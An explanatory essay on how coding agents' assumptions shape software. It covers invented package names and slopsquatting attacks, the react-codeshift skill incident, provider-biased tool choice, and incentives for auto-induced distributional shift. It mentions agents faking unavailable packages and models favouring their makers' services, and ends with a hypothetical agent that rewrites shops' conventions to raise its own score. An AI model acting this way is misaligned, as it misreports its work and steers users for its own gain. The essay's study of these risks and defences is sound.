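In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis describes how people in a conversation come to share an assumption that nobody argued for. A person who says "All Fred's children are asleep" presupposes, or takes for granted, that Fred has children. If the listeners had never heard of any children but nobody objects, they all take the children for granted from then on. Lewis calls this the rule of accommodation. It explains why it would be odd to add "and Fred has children" at the end of the sentence, since by then everyone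 has accepted that he does.

ChatGPT's advice to import a tab into Soundslice presupposed that Soundslice had an importer. Most users had no reason to object, so they accepted this and uploaded their tabs. Lewis's rule of accommodation describes their acceptance well, but it doesn't explain how the importer came to exist, because accommodation changes only what people take for granted.

Conversation can settle some matters by itself. In one of Lewis's examples, a person who controls what another may do says that some action is allowed, and it becomes allowed even if it wasn't before. Software is closer to Lewis's contrasting example, baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four "balls" (roughly, bad pitches that the batter leaves alone). Walking after three breaks the rules and doesn't change the count. Similarly, calls to `tx.create` failed, no matter how many models wrote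 them, until the people at Instant added the function.

Building something later doesn't repair earlier failures either. Ball (2018) argues in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future* that, on Lewis's theory, what a speaker said depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. How software behaved doesn't depend on later events in this way. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice before the importer existed got an error, and building the importer later didn't make the advice right when it was given.

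Lewis's qualification that accommodation works only if nobody objects is still useful for software. Instant's rules file served as an objection made in advance, and an import error serves as an automatic one.

Accommodation also has limits. MIT lecture notes on Lewis raise the question of whether people who would fill a gap in this way would also give up something they already believed. Adding a missing function differs from changing an existing one in a similar way. No working program called `tx.create`, so adding it broke nothing. If models had instead assumed that `update` never adds records, Instant could not have made that true without breaking programs that relied on `update` to add them. Instant applies that stricter behaviour only when a program sets the option `upsert: false`.

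### From guesses to tests

A claim, a call and a command each leave the developer more freedom than a test does.

| Assumption | What it fixed | What the developer still had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice | Users can import ASCII tab and hear it | Where the importer goes and how it reads a tab |
| Models' calls to `tx.create` | The function's name and the inputs it receives | What happens if the record already exists |
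| An agent's guess at a Beads command | The wording of the command | What the command does and prints |
| The refund test | The module, the function, the inputs and the status "pending" | The units, the refund limit and how money reaches the customer |

Holovaty could make ChatGPT's claim true with an importer of his own design. A developer working from the refund test has less freedom, but can change the test.

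That is much easier than changing what ChatGPT tells people, because it takes a few seconds and the shop's team has full control over the test. The best practical argument for Soundslice's decision was that building was easier than correcting the model, so it doesn't apply to most tests. It may apply if new agent sessions keep producing the same name, but even then a line in the project's instructions may be enough.

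A failing test is also a weaker sign of demand than Soundslice's error logs, which recorded tabs that many people had uploaded independently. An automated system may run the refund test 200 times a day, but all 200 failures come from one agent's guess.

A model's guess is still useful here as a design test, mainly for names. If several models, in fresh sessions, all put refunds in `billing.refunds`, a new team member will probably look there too. Their agreement on "pending" would be less useful, because refund times depend on the shop's bank.

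It is harder to find a well-documented case of a developer or a second agent building something because an agent's unapproved test required it. SecGent's repairs to satisfy its own tests are similar, but they were part of an experiment. Beads comes fairly close in ordinary use. Yegge told Software Engineering Daily that agents file tasks which other agents can complete, with the tests as one of the checks, and that Beads has significantly more test code than other code. But he didn't describe a test written before the feature it checks, or anyone building a feature to satisfy one.

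Cases in which developers build what an agent assumed may well be common but leave little trace. Developers often add a test and the code that satisfies it in the same pull request, so the project's history doesn't show which came first. Researchers could search for commits in which an agent adds a test for a missing module and somebody else adds the module later. They would also need evidence from the discussion or the session record that the test prompted the module, because the second developer might have already planned to write it.

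In all these cases, the people who built what was missing also controlled the product. Only Soundslice could add an importer to Soundslice, and only the shop's team can add a module to `billing`. But if an agent's test or install instruction names a package that does not yet exist in a public registry, a stranger may be able to publish it first.

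## Invented package names and the strangers who register them

A package is a bundle of code that someone has published for others to install. Most Python and JavaScript packages come from the public registries PyPI and npm, respectively. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). An unused name generally goes to whoever registers it first.

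Suppose the agent writing the refund function needs a package for connecting to the shop's bank. It guesses a name and runs `pip install` with it. The installer, pip, requests a package with exactly that name from PyPI. If nobody has registered one, PyPI returns a 404 "not found" error and the installation stops. The agent then has to look for the right name, but Matter found that agents often fake a package they can't get.

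If a stranger registers the guessed name a week later, the same command succeeds, and the agent no longer gets an error when its guess is wrong. The installer downloads the stranger's files and may run some of the code in them during installation, before the agent uses the package. According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), no mainstream package manager treats installation as a security-sensitive step.

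Registering names that models invent is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion*, recalls that Seth Larson, who works on Python's security, suggested the word in April 2025. The two were discussing registries' logs of requests for missing packages. Those logs could help a registry find commonly invented names, but they would be just as useful to an attacker.

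Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli` when no such package existed, and published a harmless one under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

### How often models invent package names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages named in them against the registries' lists. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

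In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) repeated the same prompt ten more times and found that about 45% of these names appeared every time and about 60% appeared at least once more. The names that recur are the dangerous ones, because a stranger gains little by registering a name that no model will produce again.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 responses in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and published corrected results.

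| Model | Invented names, as a share of package mentions | Responses with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial model in the earlier study, invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned, so the best commercial models had hardly improved in two years. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did no worse than the commercial ones, unlike the open models in the earlier study. But one large open model is not good evidence about the many small ones that developers run on their own computers.

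Newer models have replaced all five, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for their successors. The models also answered in a single response, without tools. A coding agent that tries to install an invented package will often get a 404 and correct itself, so the table describes what models write rather than what agents install.

The November correction lowered every model's rate by about a fifth; the rates in the earlier versions ranged from 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest cause was that Churilov had counted many correct import lines as inventions, because in Python the name in an import line can differ from the name of the package. For example, a program that uses the package `opencv-python` contains the line `import cv2`.

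Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, identified a similar error. Python's standard library modules, such as `json`, come with the language and don't appear in the registry. Counting them as inventions inflated hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points in their tests of eight small open models. Churilov's data did not have this problem.

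### Names that several models share

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm (earlier versions of the paper reported 127). These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or about 42%. Random errors would rarely lead models from four companies to the same name, so most of the shared names probably come from something the models have in common.

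Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts may refer to a package by an informal name, which several companies' models then learn, or that models may extend a naming convention too far. For example, programs written with Ember, a JavaScript framework, correctly import `@ember/service`, but that module comes inside Ember's main package and can't be installed separately. A model that writes `npm install @ember/service` is using a real module name where a package name belongs. Strangers can't exploit this particular mistake, because Ember's developers control every npm name that begins with `@ember/`.

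*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* found the same kind of mistake in Rust, whose packages are called crates. About 45% of the supposedly invented crates were real modules that models had treated as separate packages. More than one model produced 55% of these names, compared with 25% of the other invented names. Some of the other names came from elsewhere, such as `winuser`, which belongs to Windows. Mentioning a crate in Rust code doesn't download it, because somebody also has to add it to the project's list of dependencies.

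Models also use package names from the wrong language. According to the security company Socket, 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented in the study by Spracklen and colleagues were the names of real JavaScript packages. A stranger can still register such a name on PyPI.

Names that a model invents only once look more like slips. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes models joining familiar parts of words, such as "graph" and "orm", into plausible names, especially when a task calls for several unfamiliar libraries at once.

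When models agree on the name of a public package, their agreement is no evidence that the package exists. It also makes the name more attractive to a stranger, who could reach the users of all five models with one registration. Inside a project such as the shop's, agreement between models can be a good reason to choose a name.

### How often strangers register them

On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket. The next day, the list went into a public folder by mistake, and it stayed public until November. Churilov then studied registrations by comparing the names on the list with invented names that had never been published.

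About 1% of the names in each group had been registered (1 of the 104 on the list and 24 of the other 2,178). Publication made no visible difference, but the groups were so small that the study could reliably have detected only a large difference. Of the 25 new packages, 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect, two were empty, and npm had removed the last one, which contained malware. Researchers and registries also register names to protect them, so a registration isn't necessarily an attack.

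The models recommended at least 23 other names that had belonged to packages containing malware, which the registries had since removed.

Suppose agents name 10,000 packages, 400 (4%) of them invented, and strangers have registered four (1%) of the invented names. Checking whether each package exists would stop the other 396 but let through the four registered ones, which are the only invented names that could install anything harmful. The true number getting through could be higher, because attackers would presumably register the names that models produce most often.

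### The case of react-codeshift

React is a library for building web pages. Developers update old React code with codemods, programs that rewrite other programs. Two real tools are `jscodeshift`, which runs codemods, and `react-codemod`, a collection of them for React. On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 "skills" written by a language model to a public project on GitHub. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of these skills included instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`, but npm had no package by that name.

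In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen concludes that the model blended the names of the two real tools, as models also do with function names. A blended function name usually just causes an error, but if a package isn't already on the computer, `npx` looks for it on npm, asks permission to install it, and runs it.

Other people copied the skills. Eriksen searched GitHub and found the command in 237 repositories (projects stored there), all of which traced back to the October commit. About 100 were direct copies of the original project. One user had put the file in more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Another had changed `npx` to `bunx`, a similar command, but kept the invented name. The search could find only copies that still contained the mistake, so it can't show how many people noticed and fixed it.

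Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days. Newly claimed names usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from automatic scanners and services that copy the registry, and none afterwards. Eriksen attributed the later downloads to agents following the skill. That is plausible, but the counts don't show who downloaded the package, and some of the 12 may have come from people or slower scanners.

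Eriksen's employer, Aikido, sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in this account. The dates and the original commit are public and can be checked, but the explanation of the name is Eriksen's inference. The episode did no known harm. By 7 March 2026 the original skill's instructions had agents run the real `jscodeshift`, according to an audit by another security company, Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026).

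Agents may also run commands from ordinary documentation. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes how the documentation for MikroORM, a database tool, gives a command for a package nobody had published. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered a package name already mentioned in documentation, and that a large company's agent contacted their server within an hour.

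Soundslice built the importer that ChatGPT had described, but a stranger who registers `react-codeshift` does not have to provide a tool that updates React code. An agent cannot tell from the name alone whether the package contains one.

### Why an existing package can still be the wrong one

A developer who types a package name has usually seen it before, perhaps in the documentation or a colleague's code. If a package with that name exists, it is probably the one she meant. When a model writes the name, as Nesbitt puts it, "nobody made that assertion". The name may be correct, belong to a different package, or be made up. A successful installation doesn't show which, because it proves only that somebody has registered the name.

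The person who registered a package name that an agent invents is not necessarily an attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of `tabula`. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`, but a package named `tabula` also exists. It formats tables as plain text, has nothing to do with PDFs, and was last updated in 2012.

An import error can lead an agent to install the wrong package. The correct import for `tabula-py` is `import tabula`. If `tabula-py` isn't installed, Python reports `No module named 'tabula'`, and an agent that copies that name into `pip install` will get the wrong package without a warning from the installer.

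In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tried to measure how many wrong package names an existence check misses. Their detector first looks up each name on PyPI, then uses names and registry details to assess the packages it finds. In tests mostly on a small open model, it flagged 179 package mentions, half of which referred to packages that existed.

This figure probably overstates the number of invented names. The detector collected names from import lines as well as install commands. Of the 90 flagged mentions of existing packages, 54 were names such as `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`, which are the correct import names of well-known packages. Churilov's corrected study excludes such names. Installing packages by these names is still dangerous, but many of the models may have written correct code.

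A package missing from the public registries isn't proof of a mistake either. Schipper collected every package that agents had proposed installing on Schipper's computer in August 2026. Only one of the 34 names was missing, and it belonged to a tool that Schipper had written and never published.

### Defences

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the package exists | Names that nobody has registered | Names that a stranger has registered |
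| Requiring a minimum age | Packages published in the last few days | Strangers who registered early, and old unrelated packages such as `tabula` |
| Checking the owner and source code | Anonymous or empty packages | Convincing imitations |
| Allowing only packages that people have approved | Everything that nobody has reviewed | Mistakes made in the review |
| Pinning exact versions | Later changes to a package already in use | A wrong package chosen at the start |
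| Reserving names in the registry | Registration of known invented names | Names that the registry doesn't know about |

Minimum package ages have become easy to set. Seven package tools, including pip and npm, added or extended a setting for this between September 2025 and February 2026 (Willison, 2026). The delay gives others time to find and report malware, but an older package may still be the wrong one.

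Two facts about a package's ownership may be enough to catch careless fakes: how many people maintain it and whether it links to its source code. These provided 82% of the signal in Raj and Sahu's detector, and a simple rule based on two features worked as well as the trained version. A determined attacker can get past such a rule. Spracklen and colleagues warn that attackers can write persuasive documentation and set up a realistic source code page.

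An approved list is stronger if people have reviewed each package on it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that a list copied automatically from the registry lacks this protection, because it will include whatever strangers have registered. Giving a model registry data to consult has the same weakness, because the model will also find an attacker's package there. In tests by Djire and colleagues, providing this data reduced the share of invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language.

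Pinning means recording the exact version of each package a project uses. Developers can also record a hash, a short code computed from the package's files that changes if the files do. The installer then rejects anything different from what the team first installed. This doesn't help if the team first installed a stranger's package, because the installer will keep accepting it.

Registries can protect all their users at once by restricting which names can be registered. PyPI bans some names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. Of the more than 100 Python names on Churilov's original list, only 41 were still open to registration when PyPI's security team reviewed them. Socket found that 12 of the 18 npm names were open. npm also replaces malware it removes with a placeholder so that nobody can reuse the name.

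Asking another model to check the name is less reliable, since models make many of the same mistakes. In Raj and Sahu's tests, a second model from the same family failed on about 84% of the prompts that the first had failed on. Asking the agent directly about security does help. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that models which had installed a suspicious package without comment could recognise the danger when asked. A short security instruction, combined with an automatic check of each package's name, source and version before installation, closed most of the gap between recognising the danger and acting on it.

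A team can also limit the damage from a wrong package. In *Package Security Defenses for AI Agents*, Nesbitt (2026) recommends turning off the scripts that packages run during installation. This prevents an attack during installation, but the package's code will still run when the program imports it.

For the refund function, the safest approach is to start with the bank's own documentation, which should name any package the bank publishes. A developer can then check that the registry entry belongs to the bank. Searching the registry for the agent's guessed name can't establish who owns the package, however old or popular it is.

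## Whether agents' assumptions steer software ecosystems

When an agent invents a package name, a stranger who registers it can harm only the people whose agents install the package. Assumptions that lead to working code may have a wider effect, because developers keep that code and others copy it. If many agents make the same choice, it could spread through a software ecosystem, meaning the languages, libraries, services and habits that many projects share.

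People who say that agents steer an ecosystem may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | In the shop's case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: agents' assumptions change what people build | The shop has a `billing.refunds` module because an agent's test imported it | A comparison with similar teams that use no agent, or an agent with other habits |
| Feedback: the changed code enters training data and strengthens the assumption | A later model writes `billing.refunds` more often because it learned from shops like this one | Two models trained alike, except that only one learned from agent-written code |
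| Incentive: training rewards a model for bringing the change about, so it may come to aim at it | The agent scored higher in training when it left shops with names it found easy to use | A score that depends on the change, and an agent that gives up something now to cause it |

Agents can influence software projects without any feedback to later models, for instance if a company leaves agent-written code out of its training data. Feedback also doesn't require an incentive, since a model can learn from projects that an earlier model shaped even if neither model gained anything from shaping them.

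### What agents choose in tests

Researchers can measure an agent's preferences by giving it a task that several tools could do and recording which one it uses. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether models favour services sold by their own makers. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as storing files or passing messages between programs, for which several cloud companies sell comparable services. Ten of the 13 models came from companies whose services were compared, counting OpenAI together with its partner Microsoft. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls.

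The bias score is how often a model uses its own maker's services minus how often the controls use them. If a Google model used Google's services in 60% of its answers and the controls used them in 40%, the model's score would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' rate accounts for some services being popular with every model.

| Model | Bias when writing single answers | Bias when working as an agent |
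|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their makers in single answers. All seven that also worked as agents, building ten-file projects, favored their makers in that setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services less often than the controls did in single answers, but 16.3 points more often as an agent. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably remove the bias.

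A model's early choice of provider also affected its later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in a project's first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files that did unrelated jobs. To check whether the first file mattered, Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that used a particular provider, or named the provider in the prompt. The models mostly used the same provider in the later files, and did so more often when that provider was their own maker.

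Because the researchers set the first choice, this is good evidence that an assumption in one file can lead later code to follow it. The refund test could affect the rest of the shop's code in the same way. But in the study, the same agent wrote the early and late files, and nobody measured whether developers would have kept them. Catal and colleagues also say their results are not evidence of intent, and that the controls can't fully remove the effects of a service's popularity or documentation.

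An agent can also influence a choice by being bad at the alternatives. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, gave five models one attempt at each of 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 79.8% in Python but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, two much less popular languages. Its scores did not always follow popularity, though. It did better in Go (76.8%) and Rust (71.2%) than in C (67.8%), which ranked above both in the popularity index the researchers used.

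Gu and colleagues then had coding tools build 17 small applications, such as a library management system, with six combinations of frameworks (ready-made structures for building applications). The person running each test wrote no code and only pasted error messages back to the tool. The tools usually succeeded within three attempts with popular combinations, but with newer ones, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. A developer who keeps failing with a newer framework may well switch to a popular one, even if the agent never recommended it.

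A library's popularity is also a poor guide to how well a model uses it. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) compared libraries that do similar jobs and found that the same model could use some much better than others. Strengths differed between models, so developers who use different models could end up with different libraries.

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), a survey by the company Amplifying, examined which tools Claude Code picks in more ordinary requests. The requests, such as "add user authentication", named no tools and were made in four small starter projects. Of the 2,430 responses from three models, 2,073 had an identifiable main choice. GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests automatically, accounted for 152 of the 162 choices in its category (94%), and Stripe accounted for 64 of the 70 choices for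 payments (91%). Redux, a well-known JavaScript library for managing an application's data, was never the main choice.

The agents' most common choice overall was to write the code themselves instead of using an outside tool, which they did in 12% of cases. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a rerun with the newer Claude Fable 5, the share rose to 21.4%. The change was largest for caching, which means storing recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never written its own cache, but Fable 5 did so in 57% of cases.

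All 16 of those caches came with a note naming Redis, a popular caching tool, as a later replacement. Such a note could lead a developer to choose Redis months afterwards. In another case, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because Supabase, a service it might have used, required an account that only a person could create. An agent can pass over a tool for a practical reason that has little to do with the tool's quality or popularity.

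Amplifying sells private versions of these surveys to companies whose products the agents might choose, so it has a commercial interest in presenting agents as having a lot of influence over which tools get used. It publishes its counts and a list of the surveys' limits. For example, all the models came from one company, and Claude itself read the responses to identify the choices. Ong and Vikati also say they can't tell whether an agent picks a tool because it is good or because it appears often in the training data.

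### From preferences to adoption

An agent's choice in a starter project counts as adoption only if someone keeps it in real software. In many real projects, agents have few such choices to make. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. Only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency, an outside library the project had not used before.

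The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow preferences that earlier studies found when models wrote code outside an existing project. Much of the variety probably comes from the projects, since an agent working on a project that uses React will import React whatever it would have chosen itself. Agents' preferences can therefore matter most in new projects, where Amplifying measured them. The study of pull requests provides little evidence about new projects.

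Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found signs that AI widens the range of libraries developers use. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and compared each developer's work during periods of heavier and lighter AI use. Having AI write 30% of a developer's functions was associated with 2.2% more libraries new to that developer's code and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. The comparison can't rule out that developers turned to AI because they were already starting something unfamiliar. Even if AI caused the increase, most new projects could still use the same popular libraries.

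Changes in names are closer to the refund test. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) described many GitHub projects by 27 features of their naming style, such as the average length of function names and how often names contain underscores, and measured the average distance between projects created in the same quarter. For Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Naming in the other five languages also became more uniform in their latest quarters, though in some it had been growing more varied until then.

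The convergence coincided with the spread of AI tools, but other things changed in those years too, and Tamura and Tsugawa do not claim that AI caused it. They also compared projects whose history mentioned tools such as Claude or Copilot with projects whose history did not. The AI-linked projects used each language's usual style more often. In Python, 80.2% of their function names were in snake case (words joined by underscores, as in `issue_partial_refund`), compared with 73.2% in the other projects.

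Longer names may explain part of that difference. The study counts a name as snake case only if it contains an underscore, so a one-word name like `refund` doesn't count even though it follows Python's conventions. Function names in the AI-linked projects contained more words on average (2.75 against 2.45), which would by itself raise the snake-case figure. The features also describe only the form of names, so two projects could have identical scores even if one has `issue_partial_refund` and the other has `create_store_credit`.

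*code_transformed* (2025) reports that single-letter variable names, which most models avoid, have become less common in public code. It suggests that people may be adopting the models' style. The trend could also come from people publishing more model-written code without changing how they write their own.

In August 2025, TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of value each variable holds, became the most used language on GitHub. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes this to a "convenience loop", in which developers drift towards languages that AI handles well. The explanation is plausible, because the declarations give a model clearer limits on what it can write. But popular frameworks had also begun to use TypeScript by default, and the ranking alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed. GitHub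 sells Copilot, a coding assistant, so it benefits if developers believe that AI support should decide their choice of language.

Soundslice, Instant and Beads show that a model's assumption can change a product, but they were chosen because this happened to them, so they cannot show how common it is. A better test would use sudden changes in agents' preferences. Between Amplifying's two surveys, the most common choice changed in six of 19 categories. Researchers could check whether people who used Claude Code throughout chose different tools for new projects soon after the model changed, while people using other agents kept choosing the same ones. A year later, they could check which tools were still in use.

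### Models that change the data they learn from

Feedback would make AI's influence on software ecosystems grow from one generation of models to the next. InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) describes a loop in which developers adopt a technology because AI makes it easy, their projects become training data, and the next models handle that technology even better. Gu and colleagues suggest a similar loop, but they measured only how well existing models performed and did not track changes between generations.

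*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of models whose predictions affect what they predict. In one example, a bank's model predicts that a customer may fail to repay a loan, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. When the bank retrains its model, the new data includes defaults that the old model helped cause.

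Their notation is compact. A model's settings are θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use a model with those settings. The loss measures how wrong the model is on a piece of data Z. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here "argmin" means the settings that make the average loss smallest. After people use the model and the world changes in response, the same model is still the best possible one for the resulting data, so retraining changes nothing.

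Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose, for example, that the coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 70% raises the true chance to 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction settles at the stable point of 75%, where it equals the true chance.

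However, the model could get a slightly lower squared error by predicting about 83%. That prediction would be too high, since the coin would land heads only about 77% of the time, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this best choice the performative optimum. Ordinary retraining doesn't find it, because it fits each new model only to the latest results, without accounting for how that model's predictions will change the next results.

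"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining settles at a stable point if, roughly, the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl with a single lowest point and a small change in the model changes the data only a little. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. The loss of a large language model does not have this shape, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining coding agents will settle, though the idea of a stable point still applies to them.

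### How a small lead could grow

Consider an invented case with two possible names for a refund module, `refunds` and `refund`. At first, a share x of projects use `refunds`. In each round, agents write new projects that replace half of the old ones, and companies then train new agents on all the projects that exist. Suppose these agents choose `refunds` with probability

x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

This formula exaggerates whatever lead the more common name has. It describes a model that has learned the two shares correctly and runs at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If 60% of projects use `refunds`, agents choose it with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Averaging the old projects' 0.60 with the new projects' 0.69 gives a new share of 0.65.

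| Round | Starting at 0.60 | Starting at 0.40 | Agents that copy current shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

If `refunds` starts with a share of 0.60, it grows to 0.95 in six rounds, although nobody has judged it to be the better name. If it starts at 0.40, it nearly disappears. Shares of 0 and 1 are stable. A share of exactly 0.50 also stays the same, but any small lead grows.

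The last column assumes that agents choose `refunds` exactly as often as existing projects do. The share then stays at 0.60, apart from chance variation, even though agents write every new project and learn from one another's work. Agent-written code in training data therefore strengthens a convention only if agents choose that convention more often than it appears in the data.

A model at one of the extremes would look very accurate, because it would predict `refunds` and the module would have that name in project after project. A model at the other extreme would be just as accurate in predicting `refund`. Neither model's accuracy would show whether it had learned a sensible convention or helped to create one.

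In the basic theory, the data depends only on the model now in use. But in this example earlier models also affect the data, because half of the old projects survive each round. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call a setting with this kind of memory "stateful".

Real agents may meet some of the conditions for such a loop. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 AI wrote about 30% of the new Python functions that American developers published on GitHub, so later models have plenty of AI-written code to learn from. However, companies select and filter their training data, so the AI-written share of the code a model is trained on may be much smaller or larger than that.

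It is less clear that agents exaggerate what is already popular. GitHub Actions rose from 94% to 100% of choices between Amplifying's surveys, which is consistent with that effect. Stripe's rise from 91% to 100% is weaker evidence because the second figure is based on only 21 choices. But in one kind of project, Fable 5 chose the newer database library Drizzle 13 times and its established rival Prisma once. Redux has been popular for years but was never chosen, which would be unlikely if agents simply favoured the most common tool in their training data.

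Models from four companies invented many of the same package names, but this agreement does not establish feedback either, because the models could have learned the same mistakes from text that people wrote. To test for feedback directly, a company could train two small models on equal amounts of code and compare the names they choose. The training sets would be identical except that one would have similar human-written projects in place of the agent-written ones.

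### Learners that gain by changing their users

In the loan and coin examples, the model changes the world, but its training never rewards it for doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines what happens when training does reward this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender, for instance, could become more accurate by learning what its readers like, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

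Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is "revealed" if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to pick up the behaviour, and "hidden" otherwise. It is "pursued" if the learner behaves that way. Hiding an incentive may be enough to keep a system behaving as intended, but a change in the training method can reveal it again.

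In one of two very simple tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round, so the learner can accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

The other test is a game that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers told the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. A learner that cooperates has learned to benefit from changing its own future situation.

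Learners trained with the basic methods passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to cooperate in one round scored better in the next, so population-based training was more likely to copy it, even though the learner's own training ignored the future. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

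Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, also failed, even though it involved no copying. It kept cooperating in three of five runs of the game. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that were already good because it had cooperated before. It then credited the current move with some of the benefit of the earlier one. An incentive can therefore be revealed by accident, without anyone asking the system to plan ahead.

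Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where articles changed what readers were interested in and whether they came back. The recommender was scored on how well it predicted clicks. Population-based training made it more accurate, but also made the readership and its interests change faster. Usually, all the readers ended up being of one type. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it shows how a training method can increase such changes but not how real readers behave.

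The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each change. It largely worked in the two simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### What would give a coding agent this incentive

Most familiar ways of training a coding agent would not reward it for changing an ecosystem. A model that learns to predict a fixed collection of code gains nothing by influencing what people write next, because its predictions can't change the collection. The same is true of an agent trained on separate programming tasks if each starts from a fresh copy of a project, because its changes to one copy don't affect the next task.

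An incentive to steer projects could appear if the same agent returned to them and its later results counted towards its score. Suppose a company tries two versions of an agent for four weeks, each with its own group of shops. Version A follows each shop's existing conventions and completes 80% of its tasks every week. Version B replaces them with names and services that it handles well. This annoys people at first, and B completes only 78% of its tasks in the first week. After that, the shops' code suits B, and it completes 84% each week. B averages 82.5% overall, so the company keeps it.

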